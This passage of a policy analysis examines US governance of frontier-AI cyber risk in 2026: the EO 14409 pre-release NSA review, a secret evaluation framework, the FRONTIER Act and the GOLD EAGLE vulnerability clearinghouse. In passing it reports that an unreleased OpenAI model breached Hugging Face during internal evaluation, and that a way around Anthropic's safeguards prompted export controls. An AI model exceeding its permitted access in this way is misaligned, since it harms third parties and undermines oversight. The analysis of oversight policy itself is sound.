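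Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, that this silence exposes the banks to legal risk. If attackers later broke into one of the five banks through a flaw for which a patch existed, shareholders could sue its directors for ignoring a warning, since Delaware law expects boards to monitor serious risks and act on red flags. Investors could claim that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive had heard about from the Treasury secretary. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what Bessent and Powell had said.

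No court has decided whether such a briefing counts as a red flag. Shah also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a failure to act on the warning as an unreasonable security practice, but this argument fits other industries better because the act that created the commission largely exempts banks from its authority. The concern about competing interpretations is well founded, since Sullivan & Cromwell had to rely on news reports to explain what the officials had wanted when it advised its clients eight days after the meeting.

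Shah wants the banking regulators, the Treasury and CISA to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- conditions that would normally justify a briefing, such as credible evidence that a model is far better than its predecessors at finding or exploiting flaws
- a list of the kinds of institution that must send their chief executives, including major energy and health care organisations as well as banks
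- a written summary for those who attended, which could stay confidential
- a duty on each organisation to give the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response.

Officials may prefer to leave no record because lawyers can demand documents in court and because a written warning can limit a regulator's options later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will reconstruct the warning anyway, and that the agencies can't correct a version they never see. The proposal would help boards and courts more than the public, which would still not see the summary. Its second part goes beyond what financial regulators can require, since they do not supervise power companies or hospitals.

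The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the executive branch sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get the group's advice. Such a committee needs a charter, a balanced membership, minutes, and public notice of its meetings. An agency can close a meeting to protect secrets, but it still has to keep minutes. The act probably did not cover the bank briefing, because by all accounts the executives came to hear a warning. A conversation with one company would not normally count as a committee either. The act more plausibly covered the later meetings about an executive action, but that would depend on whether officials wanted a joint recommendation or each company's own views.

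The Department of Homeland Security can exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 2006 it exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where infrastructure operators and agencies could hold continuing private talks about threats and agree on joint advice. The department ended the council in March 2025 and later began work on a replacement. Without such an exemption, a standing group of utilities, hospitals and banks that gives the government joint advice has to meet the act's requirements. Those requirements don't apply to a one-off warning to five chief executives, which is easier to arrange but gives operators little chance to explain what they can and cannot patch.

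## US government review of models before release

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the bank briefing, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a formal procedure for the government's dealings with AI developers. A developer can ask the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide whether a new model has unusually strong cyber capabilities. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the first outside users. Participation is voluntary. Agencies finished the detailed rules in August, but the White House kept them private. By then, the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June had led critics to doubt that a company could really refuse.

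### How the order came about

The government already tested some models by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their frontier models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Administration officials disagreed about how much further to go. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made review mandatory. The draft that Trump abandoned in May gave the government 90 days with each model. According to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to impede the country's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a version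 that gave the government 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the shorter period the most significant change in the final text and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

The cut also matters to defenders, because banks and software makers that might use the model to find flaws in their own systems get it after the government does. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, as Haigh estimates, a 90-day wait could have used up half or more of the defenders' head start.

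Section 3 of the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ends with a concession to opponents of regulation. Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only that section, so it leaves the government's powers under other laws, such as export control, unchanged. Developers also could not enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

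### One model's path through Section 3

In the order, a **covered frontier model** is a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets in secret. A **trusted partner** is an organisation that gets early access to such a model.

The table shows how the procedure would apply to a developer's nearly finished model, in a hypothetical case where the model writes exploits much better than its predecessor. The order sets the 30-day maximum for government access, and the other dates are invented.

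| Day | Step | Who decides | How the developer can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | The developer | It does not ask |
| 2–10 | Officials run the classified benchmark | The government | It withholds the model or ends the test |
| 11 | The NSA's director designates the model as covered | The director, after consulting other officials | It has no veto, but the order attaches no duty to the label |
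| 12–41 | The government has access to the model | Both, since the developer has to agree | It refuses or offers fewer days |
| By 41 | The developer and officials choose trusted partners | Both | It chooses its own customers, as Anthropic did in April |
| 42 | The partners get access | The developer | It skips this stage or cancels the release |
| 72 | The public gets access | The developer | It needs no permission under the order |

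The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a model. If the model scored below the threshold, the developer would go ahead with the launch. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered but not which test the model passed or by how much.

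Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them simply as a period before release. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision and no length for the partners' head start, so the model in the example reaches the public 71 days after the developer's request. A developer could shorten this by requesting a decision while it finishes other work, if officials agree to test an unfinished model.

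The choice of partners may cause the most trouble. Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for it. A hospital group, an electricity company and a maker of security software could all help to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", one of the order's stated aims, but they would use the model very differently. The order also does not say how to settle disagreements like the one over Anthropic's 70 additional organisations in April. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that the government could use its influence over the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

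### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework with developers, and they met the deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day, citing three unnamed sources, that there was no plan to publish it.

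Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also attended, but accounts differ on how many other companies did. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions "a variety of smaller companies", while *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both could be true if there was more than one session. Nolan also reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Neither article mentions hospitals, utilities or banks, though the order gives protecting them as a reason for early access.

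The framework's contents are known only through such unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed-source models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. The person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer could therefore be unsure whether the framework applied to its model, even if it knew its exact test results. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and a group from several parts of the administration would review them.

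Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, including the safeguards. But it leaves the developer less time to make changes, and staff may already have been using the model internally for weeks. OpenAI's unreleased model breached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so delaying its release would not have prevented the breach.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed records of access. The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to the model. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, which would be a notable restriction because few rules affect how companies use unreleased models internally. It might instead mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risks while the government has the model, and a developer would want to limit how many officials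 can handle its most valuable property.

### Why leaving out open-weight models matters

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although officials discussed them at the August meeting and Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open-source AI, took part. According to Nolan, some observers think the omission helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Some developers fear it hurts them, because customers may prefer models the government has checked. Companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model.

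The omission is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Such a check would probably make little difference to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models worry US officials the most, because Chinese companies have little reason to hand unreleased models to the NSA. American developers might have volunteered their open-weight models. The government can still test any open-weight model after its release, but by then attackers can download it too.

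### Reviews before and after August

The government was already reviewing models while it wrote the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror those reviews, so three episodes from June and July are the best available evidence of how it might work.

| Developer and model | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
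| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June, after release | Anthropic suspended both for nearly three weeks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview before the planned open launch | Selected partners got it on 26 June and the public on 9 July |
| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Google disclosed this on 21 July |

OpenAI's case comes closest to the path in Section 3. The company showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, started with a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. The public got access 13 days after the partners did.

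Much less is known about what happened after August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect the UK's AISI, which depends on developers for early access. It is also unclear which models, if any, developers have submitted under the framework. The US government helps review applicants for the highest tier of Anthropic's access programme. This resembles the joint choice of trusted partners, but it does not show that the programme is part of the framework.

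### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests themselves. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but explains that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Publishing the test problems could also let the solutions leak into later models' training data.

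These arguments do not apply to the whole framework, which the order does not classify. An official told Axios that the administration would not broadcast a text merely because it was unclassified. The official was claiming a right to keep the text private, but gave no reason for doing so. One possible reason is that details of where the government stores models and how it protects them would help a thief, though the definition of a covered model and the criteria for choosing partners would not help one.

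In September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (ARI, 2026). They conceded that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, so support for publication extends beyond groups that want stricter rules.

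The letter argues that a text known only to the largest companies could entrench their models, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) agrees. Suppose a start-up with 40 employees trains a closed model for finding flaws in industrial controllers. It did not attend the August meeting and does not know whether its specialised model counts as state-of-the-art, what security the government offers for the loan of a model, or how long a decision takes. A larger rival that has read the framework can plan its launch around a review and tell customers about the review. The start-up may have no good answer if a bank asks whether the government has reviewed its model. However, it can release the model without a review, which may be cheaper than taking part.

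Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, whose reviews of the NIST framework supplied much of what is known about that framework. Security staff at infrastructure companies will not learn the threshold. If the NSA finds that a model is covered, a water utility may not hear about it, even though the utility's systems are among those at risk. A short public notice that a model had passed the threshold, without the test results, would partly solve this problem, but attackers might use it to choose which model to try to steal.

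### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models, meaning that companies cannot release them until the government agrees. Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

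The centre, a progressive research group, argues that no developer could miss the implied threat. Export controls are binding and fall outside Section 3, so a company is free to decline every step in the procedure but could still lose its market. Some opponents of regulation agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under a published licensing rule, a company would at least know what it had to do to get a licence.

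The argument is incomplete because the two cases differ. By Anthropic's account, officials acted against its models after learning of a way around the safeguards. The company had not refused a review. OpenAI complied with a request, and nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if it had refused. Google gave the government early access without any reported delay. The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

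Supporters of voluntary review can also argue that OpenAI lost only 13 days and that its partners had that time to look for flaws. A law would have taken much longer. The episodes of June and July support a narrower conclusion than the centre's, namely that the government influenced when two of the strongest models reached the public and that at least one developer gave way reluctantly. The case for calling this licensing would be stronger if the government had stopped a company that openly declined to take part.

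### A security agency or a civilian one

The order shifted responsibility for the work from the Commerce Department towards the NSA. Section 3 gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order.

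Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more than a standards body about how foreign states attack networks and has staff cleared to handle secret exploits. A realistic test may use unpatched flaws, so even the results can be dangerous. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, and its interest in using a flaw may conflict with a software maker's interest in fixing it. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency will help decide which organisations get the most capable models first. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

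The NSA could run the secret tests while the Commerce Department writes the public rules, hears complaints and reports to Congress. The order already involves both agencies, along with the Treasury and CISA, but leaves the central decision to the NSA's director.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an alternative in July. Their bill, H.R. 9925, gives authority to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It sets duties by size, measured by revenue and spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

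| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety measures |

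The top tier covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. As introduced, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the licensed organisation to report at least every six months and includes risks from the developer's internal use of models. It makes no exception for open-weight models, and publishing a model's weights can trigger a new report.

Under this bill, the hypothetical developer with the exploit-writing model would not have to give the government access to it. The developer would publish its risk assessment when it released the model. If it first shared the model confidentially with a few partners for security reasons, it could send the assessment to the under secretary and publish it later. Companies could also redact details that would endanger security, as long as they explained why, but the rules would remain public.

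Under the bill, the government could stop a release only in an emergency. If the licensed organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. By contrast, Anthropic complained that the June directive included no specific reasons. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through such orders, but it is less clear that the bill would prevent export controls issued for another reason.

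The bill defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That threshold is high, and an attack that shut down one hospital's computers for a month might not meet it. The bill would also take effect slowly. Rules for licensing the assessors are due 180 days after enactment, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire an assessor.

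Two rival proposals would give other authorities the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but not those during structured testing. Anthropic has pitched a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers this draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

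The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One dispute is over the original text, which would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but no new bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

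Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version in committee. They will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

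## The US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds

Early access to a model helps defenders find flaws, but someone still has to sort the reports and get the flaws fixed. Executive Order 14409 therefore also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI developers, infrastructure operators and agencies could combine their reports and coordinate repairs. The White House launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July 2026. The Treasury leads it, with support from the Defense Department and from the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. Companies take part voluntarily.

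### One flaw's path to a patch

Suppose a bank uses a restricted model to examine an open-source library that opens compressed files. The model finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer with a specially made file. Thousands of products contain the library, and two other organisations have already reported the same flaw in different words.

GOLD EAGLE handles the early stages of such a report. The later stages take place in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the finders of a flaw, the makers of the affected software and independent coordinators can work on the flaw in private. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. The table combines officials' statements with *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm K&L Gates.

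| Step | What happens to the bank's report | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The bank submits a description of the flaw and the evidence for it | The platform |
| Removal of duplicates | Software matches the report with the other two | Doing this automatically for large numbers of reports |
| Validation | The clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real | The same |
| Ranking | Engineers judge how urgently the flaw needs repair | A joint team from government and industry; CISA and CERT/CC already shared a ranking method |
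| Hand-over | The report opens a case in VINCE | The link; VINCE dates from 2020 |
| Contact | Coordinators bring in the library's maintainers | Nothing; CERT/CC has done this since 1988 |
| Patch | The maintainers write and test a repair | Possible help from the joint team |
| Distribution | Software makers, operators and agencies learn about the patch | A secure system that officials were still building in July |

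CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme, which aims for the agency, the software's maker and the finder to publish at the same time, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. *Gold Eagle*, an article in the technology magazine The Stack, called the new system "a lot like the old one". This is fair for the steps after the hand-over. But AI has raised the volume most in the earlier steps, and CISA considers VINCE insufficient for those without extra tools, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) reported.

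Accounts differ on which system should receive a report. A member of the institute's staff told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that VINCE would take in AI-generated reports and rank them. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August describes GOLD EAGLE as the tool for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. CISA asks people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to guidance quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. A researcher who finds a single flaw with some help from AI could reasonably choose either system.

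The executive order also gives the clearinghouse two jobs to do before anyone reports a flaw. It is supposed to coordinate scanning, so that four banks, for example, do not pay to search the same software library, and to look for flaws itself. A senior White House official said that closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would be used in the search, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, doubts that coordination will prevent much duplicate work. She told Cybersecurity Dive that it "only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. She thinks a more realistic goal is for agencies to stop duplicating one another's scans.

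Many flaws will never pass through the clearinghouse, because finders usually report them directly to the maker. CISA and the NSA seem to expect this. The day after the launch, they and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to receive vulnerability reports themselves. NTIA's participants had written their template policy for the same purpose ten years earlier.

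### No published results

At the launch, White House officials described a system for patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said it had begun to receive and rank reports, but they gave no numbers (White House, 2026). As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have published how many reports GOLD EAGLE has received, how many led to a patch or how long patching took.

There is no public list of participants either. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not say which AI developers were involved, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates found no guidance on how companies join, how the clearinghouse protects their submissions or how officials choose priorities. CISA's August fact sheet explained the tool's purpose but did not cover most of these points.

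Moussouris advised the government to "establish a baseline now", because without one nobody will know whether the clearinghouse helped. A useful baseline would include the median time from report to patch, and from patch to installation, for similar flaws before July 2026. Even a simple count would help. Despite its weaknesses, Anthropic's dashboard lets outsiders compare the number of flaws the company has reported with the number maintainers have fixed. The government has offered nothing similar for GOLD EAGLE.

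### Where a report can get stuck

The clearinghouse can improve reports without speeding up repairs. Suppose, hypothetically, that it receives 1,000 reports a week. Removing duplicates leaves 600 separate flaws, validation leaves 450, and ranking identifies 90 that need national coordination. If CERT/CC's analysts can open only 60 cases a week, the backlog of urgent flaws grows by 30 every week. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and reports could wait for weeks or months.

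Flaws must then wait for maintainers to fix them. A security specialist named Krell pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination doesn't supply engineers or maintenance windows. He added that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws on the government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, which had more than 1,600 entries. The executives who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were more hopeful that the clearinghouse could help with fixes. Its engineers could explain a flaw to volunteers and help them fix it. The clearinghouse could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions that maintainers no longer support.

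Validation may matter less than expected when the order was drafted. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, said that organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from false alarms. He sees more value in the government telling people which flaws matter and what they can do about them. Unlike volunteer maintainers, agencies know which industries foreign states and criminal gangs are targeting.

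**Disclosure deadlines** can conflict when several people find the same flaw. In the example, suppose an independent researcher told the library's maintainers on 1 August and the bank reported on 1 September. Each gives them 90 days before publishing. The maintainers plan a patch for mid-November, before the bank's deadline of 30 November, but the voluntary arrangement does not stop the researcher from publishing on 30 October. K&L Gates expects such conflicts, especially for companies that already run their own disclosure programmes. Coordinators can ask for more time, and the 2016 NTIA survey suggests that many researchers will agree if the maker keeps them informed.

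Some operators of old equipment can install a patch only when a plant closes for maintenance, or cannot install one at all. Claroty, a company that sells security products for industrial systems, expects them to keep relying on other measures, such as isolating a vulnerable machine. These operators would need the clearinghouse to explain how to reduce the risk without a patch, because a notice about a new version does little for, say, a water utility whose controller cannot run it.

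Rushing to patch flaws that AI finds may also cause **outages**. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is one documented case, at an agency with far more technical staff than a hospital has. The other failures are weaker evidence, because the government and the companies said the outages were unrelated, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

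But delaying patches is also dangerous. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a security conference in August that defenders needed "ruthless prioritization", and the agency has directed federal civilian offices to rank flaws by demonstrated risk. A bank with a hundred patches to install could use good rankings from GOLD EAGLE to rush ten and test the rest properly, but if the rankings are poor, it might rush the wrong ten and break something.

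### Legal protection for companies that share

If a bank reports an unpatched flaw, customers could use the report against it in court, and a journalist could request a copy from the government under the Freedom of Information Act. If the bank discusses the flaw with its competitors, someone might accuse them all of breaking antitrust law. If it hands over its lawyers' analysis, it might lose privilege, the right to keep that advice confidential.

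The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all four worries. It protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share information on cyber threats, exempts what they give the government from public-records requests, and preserves legal privilege. It also limits federal agencies' use of shared information to cybersecurity purposes, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). People often call the law CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency.

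These protections cover only "cyber threat indicators" (information about a threat) and "defensive measures", such as a repair. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that every submission to GOLD EAGLE qualifies. Because a university operates VINCE, it is unclear whether sending a report there counts as sharing with the federal government or the report must first go through the official federal channel. A separate programme for critical infrastructure information offers some protection against public release and use by regulators, but operators would have to apply its rules to each submission.

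In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said companies had little detail on how the law would protect them. He expects this to discourage them from reporting flaws that have no patch yet, the ones the clearinghouse most needs.

Independent researchers have weaker protection. Many told NTIA in 2016 that they feared legal action. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and any administration can change it.

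### Lapses, short extensions and the deadline in December

Congress wrote the 2015 law to last ten years and has since extended it only for months at a time, usually in bills that fund the government.

| Period | Status of the law | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Let it expire during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Extended it in the bill that ended the shutdown |
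| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Passed the next funding bill a few days late |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Extended it, with retroactive effect from the first lapse |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Extended it in another temporary funding bill |

The extension was retroactive (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), so companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps regained their protection, though they could not have counted on that at the time.

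On 5 December 2026, the 2015 law had six days left in force. Two days earlier, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken the first procedural step towards a new funding bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Senators had not yet released its text. Representative Joe Courtney expected the next temporary funding measure to last into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). That measure could include another short extension of the law, as before.

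Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep the section, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thune wanted to combine the defence bill with the funding bill, but Democrats and Republicans were still arguing over money for the war with Iran.

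Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has been the main obstacle to a stand-alone renewal. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support a long extension if it also barred the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials, whose contacts with social media companies angered Paul.

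It is uncertain how much a lapse would damage GOLD EAGLE. A senior White House official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Trade groups made the same argument to Congress in July. However, the first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the year after the law first expired.

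Daniel added that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Short extensions probably hurt GOLD EAGLE more than they hurt Daniel's members. Established groups can rely on existing contracts and habits, but GOLD EAGLE is new and has to persuade companies to send it their most sensitive findings. Daniel favours renewing the law unchanged for a few years and using that time to update it for AI.

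### Is the Treasury the right agency?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, argues that Congress had already given this job to CISA, and that the administration hollowed out the agency and then built a substitute. He would restore CISA's staff and its relationships with infrastructure operators. Moussouris points to trust, since researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such history with the Treasury.

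The best argument for the Treasury is that it knows the banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos and have money to spend on repairs. CISA helps run the clearinghouse, and CERT/CC still handles contact with software makers, so a researcher may never have to deal with the Treasury. That answers part of Moussouris's objection but not Stamos's. CISA has been issuing fewer alerts, which Daniel attributes to lower staffing and funding, and a new intake system doesn't replace the people who used to write those alerts. The arrangement may change again. In late November, the White House said it was reorganising its cyber operations after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

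### Overlap with industry groups

Companies already shared threat information within their industries through ISACs, and during 2026 they built new projects for flaws found by AI. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell, the Linux Foundation started Akrites, and Chainguard started Athena. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government did not put more resources into existing channels. Stamos thinks the private sector is doing well without it.

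CISA responds that GOLD EAGLE supplements these efforts. ISACs and the clearinghouse could divide the work sensibly, since an ISAC knows its members and their equipment, while the clearinghouse can see when a flaw in one library affects banks, hospitals and power companies at once. The flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, took CISA and industry months of joint work in 2021 because companies did not know which of their products contained it. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thinks small operators such as local governments have the most to gain because they cannot look for new flaws on their own.

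But the agencies have not publicly explained who should report a flaw to whom, or in what order. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the new projects, expects "some flowchart" for each flaw. Until there is one, the bank in the example might have to report to its ISAC, the library's maintainers and GOLD EAGLE, and each copy of the report could leak.

### A store of unpatched flaws

VINCE could become one of the most attractive targets on the internet. An attacker who broke into it would get a list of serious, unfixed flaws and notes on how they work. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects separately if one database holds the "bug jackpot".

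Her concern looked more pressing in November, when the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau did not disclose what the attackers might have seen. The breach shows that attackers can get into the department that leads the clearinghouse, but it is not evidence of how secure VINCE is, because the bureau's systems are separate from that platform.

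Officials said in July that they were working on a way to distribute information without leaks. Large collections of flaws would exist even without GOLD EAGLE, since Anthropic alone had tens of thousands of candidate flaws by November. The clearinghouse adds to the danger by gathering findings from many companies and marking the most important ones, so an attacker wouldn't have to sort them. It could limit the damage by deleting technical details as soon as the software's maker has them, or by storing them separately from the rankings.

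### Could intelligence agencies keep the flaws?

The NSA's conflicting interests in using flaws and in getting them fixed matter here too, because the executive order told the Treasury to consult the agency's director when it formed the clearinghouse. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also sponsors Carnegie Mellon's institute. K&L Gates notes that centres of this type must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, but must also be independent and free of conflicts of interest. The firm adds that governments created them so that companies could trust them with sensitive data.

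The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules have been public since 2017, to decide whether to reveal a flaw it knows about or keep it secret. The White House announcement of GOLD EAGLE does not mention this process or promise to disclose every flaw. The 2015 law's restriction to cybersecurity purposes gives companies some protection if their submissions meet the law's conditions.

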